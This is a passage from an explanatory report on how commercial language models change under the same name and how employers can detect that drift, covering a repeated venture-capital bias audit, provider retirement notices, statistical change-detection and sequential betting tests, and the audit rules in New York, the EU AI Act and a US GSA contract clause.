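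Even if the retailer never touches its hiring tool, the tool can start to treat applicants differently.

| What changes | Who changes it | How it could affect the retailer's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | A newly trained model scores the same applications differently |
| System prompt and other instructions | Retailer or its software vendor | Somebody adds a paragraph about company culture, which can open a racial gap |
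| Filters | Provider | A stricter safety filter blocks applications that mention a prison sentence or an illness |
| Default settings | Provider | The model stops reasoning before it answers |
| Connected tools | Retailer or its software vendor | The model starts to look applicants up online and finds more about some groups than others |
| People using the system | Nobody in particular | The retailer opens stores in a new region and gets different applicants |

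The provider's changes are the hardest for the retailer to notice. Facchini calls it "version drift" when the provider serves the same model under the same identifier but changes how it is served, for instance by adding a filter or changing the default settings, and "product drift" when the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind the identifier.

Version drift and product drift both happened in 2026. Anthropic's Fable models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July, and Fable 5 came back with the same weights and a new safety filter, which is version drift. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August, and from 8 October it sent all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is product drift. An employer that audited Gemini 3.7 Flash on its first day would have lost access to it eight weeks later. The employer's software would have kept working under the old model name, and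 the employer would have learned of the switch only by reading Google's changelog.

A change in who uses a system matters most for overall rates of bias. Suppose a chatbot gives slanted answers to 1% of calm political questions and 10% of angry ones. If 5% of political questions are angry, the overall rate is 1.45%. If an election raises that share to 30%, the overall rate rises to 3.7%, even though the model has not changed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, suggest that a chatbot's political bias does not exist independently of the people who use it. That seems too strong for a paired test, where the tester fixes the questions, but it is right about rates measured in real use, such as OpenAI's estimate of 0.01%.

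### The first evidence, from 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, gave GPT-4 the same prompts in March and June 2023. According to the software company Nanonets, the model's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the model. In a passage quoted by the law firm Foley, the researchers concluded that users need to monitor such services continuously.

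Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed with the many people who took this to mean that GPT-4 was getting worse. They found no evidence that the model had lost any ability, only that it responded differently to certain prompts, so users needed slightly different wording to get the same quality of work. A program can fail to run as written just because the model put formatting marks around it.

That offers little reassurance about a bias audit. The retailer's tool sends the same instructions with every application, so if the model starts to respond differently to those instructions, different people get interviews, regardless of what the model could do with other wording. But the 2023 study did not measure bias in decisions about people, and OpenAI has long since replaced both models the study tested. The study is now useful mainly as the first clear demonstration that a model can change while its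 name stays the same.

### A venture-capital test, repeated after a year

Facchini, at the Technical University of Munich, tested whether a bias audit still holds a year later. In each prompt, Facchini told a model that it was an experienced venture capitalist, described a start-up that had built an AI tool for learning languages, and asked whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. The 36 names suggested women and men of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. Each founder had studied at one of three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or one of three less famous ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged all 216 combinations of name and university 25 times.

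Facchini tested four models on 14 September 2025 and six on the same date in 2026. On 18 and 19 October 2026, six models judged the original pitch again, along with five new pitches. The three rounds totalled 248,400 calls over 13 months.

The main result is the elite premium, which is how much more money founders from elite universities received on average than other founders, counting a refusal to invest as zero. Facchini reports it as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave elite founders €16,950 more on average, and the standard deviation was about €36,000, so *d* was 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

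By the second round, GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four original models that Facchini could still test in the same way.

| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it | Premium (*d*), 2025 | Successor tested in September 2026 | Successor's premium (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Still available; shutdown set for 14 January 2027 | 0.47 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | Shut down on 1 June 2026 | 0.42 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.41 |
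| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Withdrawn from the hosting service used for the test on 14 May 2026 | 0.24 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0.77 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Retired on 31 May 2026 | 0.23 | Mistral Large 2512 | 0.51 |

### The model that kept its name

OpenAI sells GPT-4.1 under a dated identifier for customers who want a model that stays the same. The two September rounds used identical prompts, yet GPT-4.1's elite premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37, or from 14% of the average investment to 11%. Its premium for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. The penalties for founders who had studied in China or Britain rather than the United States shrank by 60% and 79%, respectively.

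Facchini tested nine such effects together for any change between the two years. If nothing had changed, differences this large would occur about one time in 200 (p = 0.005). But no single change was significant after correction for the nine comparisons, with each name counted as one case. The change for French names came closest, with a corrected p-value of 0.131.

These results are compatible, because several shifts that are each inconclusive can together be larger than chance would usually produce. There is fair evidence that GPT-4.1's pattern of bias changed, but not of which biases changed. Facchini calculated the individual p-values with a method designed for small numbers of names. The joint p-value deserves some caution because it appears to come from a standard formula, which tends to give p-values that are slightly too low with only 36 names.

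The October round makes it more plausible that the change over the year was real. GPT-4.1's elite premium hardly moved over those five weeks, from 0.37 to 0.38, and none of the nine effects changed detectably. But for women and for Latinx and Kurdish founders, the change over a year was at most about twice the change over five weeks, so it may be ordinary variation.

Almost all of the fall in the premium came from the American universities. GPT-4.1 gave Harvard graduates €29,269 more than Utah graduates in 2025 and €17,629 more in 2026, while the gaps between Oxford and Sussex and between Tsinghua and Harbin stayed nearly the same. Facchini looked for this pattern after seeing the data, so it needs confirming. If it is real, an auditor who had used only British universities would have reported that the premium had not changed.

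Nobody outside OpenAI knows why the answers changed. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output, but no document shows such a change between the two tests. Facchini did not record in 2025 which model the server reported, so OpenAI could also have served a different model under the same name. "Version drift" is therefore an interpretation of this result. Either change would cause the same problem for an employer relying on the 2025 audit, but the remedies differ, because a promise to keep the weights fixed would not prevent a change in how the provider serves them.

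### The models that replaced the others

When a provider retires a model, its customers usually move to the successor, which the old audit does not cover. In all four pairs in the table, the nine effects taken together differed significantly between the old model and the new one.

The clearest change was in DeepSeek's models. Facchini's figures imply that the 2025 model funded about 62% of elite founders and 56% of the others, while its successor funded about 91% and 57%. Among funded founders, the gap in the amount shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. The overall premium still more than doubled, because the new model favoured elite founders mostly by turning others away instead of giving them less. An auditor who had found the bias in the amounts in 2025 and rechecked only those in 2026 would have reported that more than two thirds of it had gone.

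The choice of measure can also affect whether a bias seems to grow or shrink. From Mistral's older model to its newer one, *d* rose from 0.23 to 0.51 while the gap in euros fell from €24,084 to €19,691. The newer model's amounts varied much less, so its smaller gap was larger relative to that variation. OpenAI's models showed the opposite pattern on the same day in September 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly twice GPT-4.1's gap in euros (€24,987 against €12,966) but a slightly lower *d*. Publishing only one of these measures can mislead readers about whether a newer model is fairer, so it is better to publish both.

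OpenAI's pair is the only one in which Facchini tested both models on the same day. For the others, a difference could come from the new model or from changes in how the provider served models during the year. That limits what the study can establish about causes, but it hardly matters to a fund that audited DeepSeek-V3.1 in 2025 and now uses its successor, because the whole difference between the two systems affects the fund, whatever caused it.

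A model's results can change a lot in five weeks. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 in September to 0.88 in October, and the gap in euros nearly doubled, from about €37,000 to €71,000. The share of its answers that named exactly €420,000 rose from 4.7% to 28.2%. The change was significant after correction. Both runs used the same prompts and settings, and every response listed the same model name. With only two runs, Facchini could not tell whether Anthropic had changed something or whether Fable 5.1 varies this much from one run to another.

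GPT-5.6 Sol's results show why an auditor should not assume that every difference is drift. Its premium was 0.27 in the first half of the September run and 0.42 in the second half, though that difference was not significant after correction. Its later fall from 0.34 to 0.17 may reflect the same instability. An auditor who runs a test once cannot know how much the result would vary the next day, so when she repeats the test a year later, she cannot tell an update from noise.

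### How much notice providers give

Facchini also examined the public documents of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's models. The table shows how much notice, as of October 2026, each company said it would give before retiring a generally available model.

| Company | Stated notice | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
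| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement among the models tested |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days if it redirects requests to another model | Published only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not give a reason. Facchini could compare a promise with what the company did in only these two cases, so they don't show how often providers fall short.

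The promises also have little legal force, because they are in documentation that the companies can edit at any time, and none of the standard contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. Google's terms allow the company to discontinue a service at any time without liability. Large customers may have negotiated better terms. One person coded all the documents, with help from a language model, so another reader might classify some passages differently.

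Facchini stresses that no notice period is as long as the year for which a New York audit counts, but a customer needs only enough notice to test the replacement before switching. Facchini's third round covered six models in two days, so 60 days should be plenty for a paired test, though an audit based on real hiring records takes longer. Three days would be too short for most employers.

The more serious gap is that notice periods cover the retirement of a model but not changes to one still in use. Four of the six companies offer fixed versions of their models, but only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model itself will not change, and even that promise excludes the infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. A provider can therefore change the answers a customer's tool gets without breaking any promise. Customers who use a general name such as "latest" have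 even less protection, since Mistral tells them that changes may affect them without notice.

### How much an old audit is still worth

Facchini's study also provides good evidence that old audits remain partly useful. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five providers and 13 months. In 14 of those runs, this held for at least 34 of the 36 names. Facchini suggests that the models learned this bias from similar training text, which reflects investors' past preference for such founders. A fund that found the bias in one model in 2025 had good reason to expect it in the next model.

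The premium also appeared when the October round used other businesses, including a bookkeeping tool, a physiotherapy app and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. It was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and significant after correction in 33. The three combinations without a significant premium all involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

But Facchini chose the elite premium for this study partly because it was large and appeared in all the models. Smaller biases, or ones that developers try to remove, may not last as long. Developers have an obvious reason to reduce race and sex bias, whereas a preference for Harvard graduates is legal and some investors would defend it. Gao and colleagues' hiring test, described earlier, found that GPT-3.5 favoured White names while most later models favoured Black ones, so the direction of a bias can also change.

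Facchini also formed the main theory only after seeing the results of the first two rounds, so those rounds cannot count as an independent test of it. The theory is that a whole class of models can share a bias, while the evidence for it applies only to one model on one date. Facchini wrote down a plan before the October round, but kept it private, amended it once after collecting the data, and used a different main measure from the one it specified. The planned analysis is also available and gives much the same results.

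Even without a model update, the measured size of a bias varied from pitch to pitch. For every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest premium on any pitch was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest. GPT-4.1's premium in 2025 was only 1.3 times its premium a year later. An audit based on one pitch may therefore be further off because of the pitch than because of its age. However, the models judged the pitches in a fixed order, so some of the variation between pitches could come from changes during the run.

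A clean result loses more of its value with age than a finding of bias does. Auditors can check a new model for a bias they found in the old one, but a clean result doesn't indicate where a new bias might appear. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave women slightly more money than men (*d* = 0.19), which an auditor with a tolerance of 0.20 might have let pass. Its successor's figure was 0.54. This increase is one of only two changes between old and new models, out of 36, that remained significant after the strictest correction.

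### Published findings retested on newer models

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how research about language models ages. Zou also co-wrote the 2023 study of GPT-4. Queen and Zou repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on models from a panel of 20, which eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to estimate how much of the original effect remained in the newest models. On this scale, 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it has disappeared.

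They counted a finding as expired if a fifth of the effect or less remained.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) |
| Persists | 8 (16%) |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) |

Most of the expired findings were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. Queen and Zou classed social biases as weakened, so their evidence suggests that these biases have shrunk but not disappeared. One kind of bias did expire, as models no longer decline to answer noticeably more often in Arabic than in English.

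A model can still be biased after a finding has expired. If a paper reported a gap of 10 percentage points, the finding would count as expired at a gap of 2 points, and that gap could still affect 20 of the retailer's 1,000 applicants. The verdicts also describe a trend across models, and Queen and Zou point out that an expired effect can still be strong in some of them. An employer that uses an older or smaller model cannot assume that the model's bias has faded.

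The decline has several possible causes. Developers may have fixed faults that became well known, or trained their models on the published tests without fixing much else. Widely cited findings also tend to be striking, and some of the original estimates were probably too high. If so, part of the decline does not reflect a change in the models.

Language models used as judges prefer their own answers more than they used to, which is one of the three findings that strengthened. If a tester repeats an old political test with a newer LLM grader, the score may therefore change even if the answers are the same.

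Queen and Zou found that most of the 50 effects had disappeared or shrunk substantially within 15 months of publication. Together with Facchini's results, this suggests treating the size of any published bias as provisional after about a year. Facchini's results give no reason to expect steady improvement, however, since two of the four successor models had a much higher *d* for the elite premium than the models they replaced.

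### Tests that are old when they appear

Much published research on language models is out of date from the start. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparative studies of language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results went online. In 2026, 69% of the publications tested models that were at least a year old. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* cites an Oxford study of AI health advice that used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. By the time Axios reported on the study in February 2026, ChatGPT was running on GPT-5.2.

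Peer review accounts for part of the delay. In 2024 the median model was 504 days old in journal articles but 226 days old in preprints, which researchers post online before review. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on Queen and Zou's work, advises researchers to post their results before peer review, or even to skip review if the findings would be out of date by the time the reviewers replied. Posting the results of bias tests before review seems sound, provided the researchers also publish their data so that others can look for mistakes.

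However, outsiders may no longer be able to rerun the test. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models it names could no longer be queried on 17 August 2026. Its list of retired models includes Google's Gemma 3 12B, whose hosting service had dropped it a month earlier. But anyone can download Gemma's weights, so a tester with a suitable computer can still run it. An employer that runs downloaded weights on its own computers also controls when the model changes, and no provider can replace it without the employer's knowledge.

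## How to keep testing a system that changes

An employer that rents a commercial model cannot stop the provider from changing it, but can detect changes for a few cents or dollars a year by comparing the model's answers with earlier ones. Finding out whether a change affected applicants requires another bias test. An employer that repeats an ordinary bias test every month has nearly an even chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

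### Noticing that the model has changed

A model's answers vary by chance, so a tester who gets a different answer today cannot conclude that the model is different. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two batches of answers instead. The tester sends the model 25 short passages from Wikipedia to continue and saves ten answers to each. Some time later she collects ten more. She then takes pairs of answers to the same passage and counts the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the batches is

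average matches within the old batch + average matches within the new batch − 2 × average matches between the batches

Suppose two old answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two new ones, but an old answer and a new one match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If nothing had changed, the distance would be close to zero. To see whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random piles and measures the distance again, a thousand times. If only ten shuffles produce a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.01.

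In trials on five open models, this test typically caught a compressed or watermarked version 77% of the time. When the researchers trained a model further on programming examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the test passages had nothing to do with programming. That is encouraging for the retailer, because it suggests that a change to the weights for any purpose tends to show up in unrelated answers.

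The researchers then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven services gave answers that did not match the weights Meta had published, and no audit cost more than a dollar. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed.) Outsiders have no published weights to compare with OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so a customer can only compare a model's current answers with past ones, which the customer must have started saving before the change.

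*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that with smaller models, the test caught a switch to a compressed version less than a fifth of the time. Often it caught only about one in 20, which is how often it would raise an alarm if nothing had changed. The paper also found that differences in the software that runs a model can set off the test even when the model is the same. That is a false alarm for somebody who wants to know whether the provider swapped the weights, but not necessarily for the retailer, which cares about any change that could alter its shortlist.

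A positive result does not show whether the model has become more biased. The model may have started to phrase its reasons differently while giving every applicant the same score as before. Differences in answers are only loosely related even to differences in accuracy. When Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared services on programming tasks, the distance between two services' answers accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. A negative result does not rule out new bias either. If the provider adds a filter that blocks applications mentioning a prison sentence, the test will miss it because the Wikipedia passages will never trigger the filter.

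### Checking every hour

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimate that running Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test every hour, with hundreds of prompts each time, would cost $146 a year for one model at GPT-4.1's prices. Their own method would cost 14 cents. It sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token back, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so the method compares their averages over two successive days. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of extra training.

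The researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Of these, 34 were in models with downloadable weights, and none were on the 19 OpenAI services they followed. The researchers also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

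Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. A provider can also block the method. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 through that gateway, though not through its own API.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, describes a test that needs only the model's ordinary output. The tester sets the randomness to its minimum and looks for prompts where the first word of the response still varies between runs. On such a prompt, two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word, so even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie and leave only one of them. The researchers found at least one such prompt for about three quarters of 131 services. They checked 53 services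 daily for 23 days and saw lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, which began on 29 January when the company started sending requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per service per year.

Neither method shows what changed or whether the change matters. Both also monitor only the API, and a product built on the same model can change separately. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which somebody altered the system prompt of Grok on the social network X. The company blamed two of them on rogue employees. A test of Grok's API would presumably have missed all three.

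It makes sense to use these methods as a trigger for bias tests. The retailer could run one of them hourly and repeat its bias test whenever the alarm goes off. At the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues observed, this would add less than one bias test a year. The retailer would still need some tests on a fixed schedule, because the alarms don't detect changes in who applies.

### Why monthly tests raise false alarms

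Suppose the retailer tests its model every month with 1,000 new pairs of applications and uses the usual 5% threshold. If the model is unbiased and never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, the same as for twelve tests run at once. After five years the chance is 95%.

The retailer might instead combine each month's pairs with all the earlier ones and recalculate the p-value. Even as the sample grows, the p-value fluctuates, so each recalculation gives the retailer another chance to find it below 0.05. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking is certain to find a "significant" result eventually, even if there is no bias.

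The Bonferroni correction described earlier covers a year of monthly tests but leaves the retailer no allowance for a thirteenth. The retailer could instead halve the threshold each time, using 2.5% for the first test and 1.25% for the second, which keeps the total below 5% however many tests it runs. By the twelfth test the threshold is about one in 80,000, so a bias that appears in December would have to be far larger than one in January for the retailer to notice it.

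### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that the retailer can check as often as it likes. In the test, an imaginary sceptic starts with one dollar and bets on each successive pair that the model treats men and women differently. If the model is fair, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large gain is evidence of bias.

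For each pair, let x be 1 if the model accepts the application under a man's name and 0 if it rejects it, and let y be the same for the woman's name. The sceptic's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(x − y)

where λ, the stake, is a number between −1 and 1 that the sceptic must choose before seeing the outcome. A positive λ is a bet that the model favours men, and a negative one is a bet that it favours women. If the model makes the same decision under both names, x − y is zero and the money does not change.

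With λ at 0.5, the sceptic's money is multiplied by 1.5 each time the model accepts only the man in a pair, and halved each time it accepts only the woman. If the first five disagreements all favour the man except the third, the sceptic's dollar becomes $1.50, $2.25, $1.13, $1.69 and $2.53. The tester raises the alarm if the money ever reaches $20. At this stake, eight disagreements in a row in favour of men would be enough.

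The threshold of $20 keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. Suppose the model is fair and the sceptic has a chance p of ever reaching $20. A sceptic who stopped playing at that point would end up with at least 20 × p dollars on average. But a fair game that starts with one dollar cannot pay more than one dollar on average, so p is at most 1/20, or 5%. The argument doesn't depend on the number of pairs, so the limit holds over a month, a year or the whole life of the tool.

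The size of the stake matters a lot. In the earlier example of 1,000 résumés, the model accepted 60 only under name A and 30 only under name B. If a tester got the same counts using many men's and many women's names, the sceptic's dollar would end up as follows.

| Stake (λ) | Money after 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | $13 |
| 0.2 | $70 |
| 0.33 | $163 |
| 0.5 | $34 |
| 0.8 | Less than a cent |

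Even a sceptic who is right does not reach $20 if she stakes too little, and goes broke if she stakes too much. The best stake here is one third, but nobody could have known that in advance. Chugg and colleagues therefore start the stake at zero and adjust it after every pair, using a formula that depends only on past results. The 5% guarantee still holds because each stake is set before the outcome it applies to.

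Being able to check the results at any time makes the evidence on any given day somewhat weaker. Even with the ideal stake, $163 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006, compared with 0.0016 from McNemar's test on the same data. McNemar's test is the better choice for a tester who will test only once, but a tester who plans to keep watching gets an alarm she can trust in return for the weaker evidence.

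Chugg and colleagues compared a betting test with repeated ordinary tests on data about credit, income and health insurance. The betting test usually detected unfair models sooner than repeated tests corrected with shrinking thresholds. Uncorrected repeated tests were occasionally faster, but only when they also raised false alarms about half the time or more. In another trial, the researchers used a fair model for the first 400 rounds, then swapped in an unfair one. The betting test detected the change and kept its guaranteed false-alarm rate.

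The same method works on real applicants. The tester takes the model's decisions on one man and one woman at a time, and the game tests whether the model selects men and women at equal rates. The method can also allow for a tolerance. To ignore gaps of up to five percentage points, the sceptic plays two games, one with x − y − 0.05 in the formula and one with y − x − 0.05, and raises the alarm if either turns a dollar into $40.

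The guarantee depends on a steady supply of new applications. If the retailer sends the same 12 pairs every month, the sceptic can reach $20 by repeatedly winning the same few bets, even if the system has no general bias. An outside checker also needs to know how the tester chose the stakes, because a tester who picks them after seeing the outcomes can produce any result. If the tester publishes the formula for the stakes at the start and the outcomes as they arrive, anyone can redo the multiplication.

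### When the tester cares about change

A betting test of this kind checks whether the model has been fair all along. A tester who has already audited a model may only need to know whether its behaviour has shifted since. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a sequential test for this, with an adjustable tolerance for small shifts. It compares scores for a chosen behaviour rather than the raw text, so it fills the gap left by Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test. In trials on toxic language and translation quality, it detected changes with a few hundred prompts. It seems a tester could also use it on the difference between men's and women's scores.

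*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting the tester change what she looks for. A new sceptic joins the game with a dollar at every observation, so there is still money to bet when a change comes after a long quiet period. The sceptics can bet on any feature of the text, including features that a language model suggests during the test. The tester needs a sample of answers from before the change, and 30 were enough in the researchers' trials.

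With so many sceptics, a false alarm will eventually occur, and the threshold controls only the average number of observations before it does. A threshold of 20 guarantees an average of at least 20 observations, which is very few. If the retailer tests 1,000 pairs a month and will accept one false alarm a year, it needs a threshold of 12,000.

Freedom to change the target is valuable because bias can move. Facchini recalls a study of ride-sharing apps whose drivers had discriminated when choosing which requests to accept. After the apps changed what drivers could see at that stage, researchers no longer found discrimination there. They found it instead in the rides that drivers cancelled after accepting, which monitoring acceptances alone would have missed.

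Zhou, Vossler and colleagues allow similar freedom within a single audit by letting the auditor choose, after each result, which group of cases to examine next and whether to stop. In their experiments, this sometimes gave a firm conclusion after only 20 observations. They warn that passing such an audit shows only that this auditor's search found no problem, which means little if the auditor is weak.

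### A public record of what models answer

The retailer can save its own model's answers, but nobody is doing this systematically for the public. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Metaxa and Engler propose systems that would put the same questions on a wide range of political topics to many language models every day or week, and keep every answer. Without such a record, a scholar can't later find out what a chatbot told voters a month before an election, because nobody can query last month's model. A few projects have covered limited periods. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), for example, followed 12 models through one election season.

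Metaxa already helps run a small version called AI Watchman, described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025). It asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues, and publishes how often they refuse. Each round takes about ten days. Overall, the models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the requests. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began to refuse more material about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 refused more about abortion, while Texas was passing a law on abortion pills. According to Metaxa and Engler, the rise in abortion refusals was gone a week later. They caution that neither observation proves a cause.

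More basically, both findings could be due to chance. AI Watchman sorts its topics into 52 categories. If someone checked each category for a jump at the 5% level, two or three would appear to jump by chance in every round, on average, for each model. Such a false alarm would look like a brief rise in one category, though the changes may well be real. The methods of the previous sections would help, as would deciding in advance what counts as a jump.

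A long-running monitor also has to keep its own method constant. AI Watchman recognises refusals by a list of phrases drawn from each model's first round, so a model that starts to refuse in new words will seem to refuse less. In that first round, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals cited the length of the text. From 15 August 2025 the researchers shortened texts refused for this reason and tried again, which may have lowered the refusal rate from then on without any change in the model.

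Refusal rates also do not show whether a model slants the answers it does give. To reveal slant, a public record would need to include mirrored questions like Anthropic's and the model's answers, so that people with different ideas of neutrality could grade them. Metaxa and Engler doubt that neutrality always serves the public, because they consider misinformation more common on the right, but readers who disagree with them could still use such a record.

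The most immediate obstacle is cost. Because answers vary, Metaxa and Engler say that a monitor should ask each question 15 to 25 times. Even with 20 answers, if a model refuses a question 20% of the time, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so a small change would show up only across many questions. A monitor that put 1,000 questions to ten models, 20 times each, every week would collect 10.4 million answers a year. At 500 tokens per answer and $12 per million tokens, they would cost about $62,000, not including grading. A foundation could easily afford this, but an individual researcher could not. One volunteer project that ran standard benchmarks on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

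Metaxa and Engler ask AI companies for cheaper access, foundations and universities for shared infrastructure, and a future US administration for a research programme at the National Science Foundation. They also want legislators to protect researchers from lawsuits, because some social media companies have taken legal action against people who studied their platforms. Given what happened with social media, they do not expect companies to supply the data voluntarily for long.

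Chatbots increasingly store information about their users, so even a well-funded public monitor that tests from an account with no history may collect different answers from those a regular user gets. The monitor would also have to replace some of its questions regularly so that developers cannot train on them, while keeping enough old ones to compare results over time.

### When the rules require a new test

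Legal rules differ on what should prompt a new test. New York City requires tests on a schedule, while the EU's AI Act and the US government's purchasing rules tie them, in different ways, to changes in the system.

| Rule | What prompts a new test | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A year has passed | An independent auditor |
| EU AI Act, for hiring tools | A "substantial modification", with monitoring in between | The provider of the tool |
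| US General Services Administration clause | The buyer decides, with notice of some changes | The government agency |

A yearly deadline is easy to enforce because anyone can read the date on an audit, but it applies regardless of how often the model has changed. Facchini would have regulators require new audits when the model changes, and make providers announce those changes and state in every response which version of the model produced it. Stating the version would cost providers little and settle many arguments. But audits tied to model changes would miss a change in the applicants, and a provider might not announce a change it thought harmless. The safest rule would require a test after every announced or detected change and at least once a year.

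The AI Act comes closer to this. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and the provider must assess such a system against the Act's requirements before selling it. For hiring tools, the provider can do this without an outside body. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Providers therefore have a reason to list as many future changes as possible in the first assessment. If a provider writes there that it will move to newer language models from time to time, it may be able to argue that a new model is not a substantial modification.

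Between assessments, the provider must run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses data on how the tool performs throughout its life. The employer must monitor the tool in use and report serious problems. These duties produce evidence that outsiders would want, but the Act does not require anyone to publish it.

It can also be unclear who is responsible for noticing a change. If a software firm builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model, the firm is the tool's provider, but OpenAI decides when the model changes. If the retailer uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, the retailer can legally become the provider. Facchini similarly criticises earlier proposals for continuous auditing for assuming that the organisation that monitors a system can also change it.

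The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so an employer needs to check the amended text for the date that applies.

In July 2025, the Trump administration announced that US federal agencies would buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". In December, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04 on how to write those principles into contracts. Including them does not help much if the model changes after the agency signs the contract. A clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, addresses this problem. It took effect on 19 October 2026, and *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes its terms.

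Before replacing a model, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. Even 15 days is enough for a paired test. The agency may also run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it, with the contractor's instructions and filters in place. This right to test would probably do more to reveal bias than anything else in these three sets of rules, because it covers the whole system and the agency picks the questions.

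The clause also covers changes to a model that keeps the same name. If the contractor identifies a material change that makes the model perform worse, makes it less truthful or weakens its safeguards, it must tell the agency within seven days and explain what changed and how it tested the change. But the seven days start when the contractor notices the harm, so an agency may use the changed model for months before it is told. A change that widened a gap between men and women might not count if the contractor didn't see it as poor performance or a weaker safeguard.

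A contractor that resells another company's model only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the new version. Zava recommends that private buyers ask for similar terms but doubts that they have the government's bargaining power. The retailer could at least ask for a period in which both versions are available.

Companies also retire the tools used for testing. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, and OpenAI scheduled its Evals service, which customers use to run their own tests, to close the same day. Sonnet 4.5 was the grader in Anthropic's 2025 political test, so anyone who repeats that test now needs a different grader, and that change alone may alter the scores. A tester who plans to compare results over several years should use a grader with downloadable weights and keep a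 copy.

### Who pays, who gets access and who does the work

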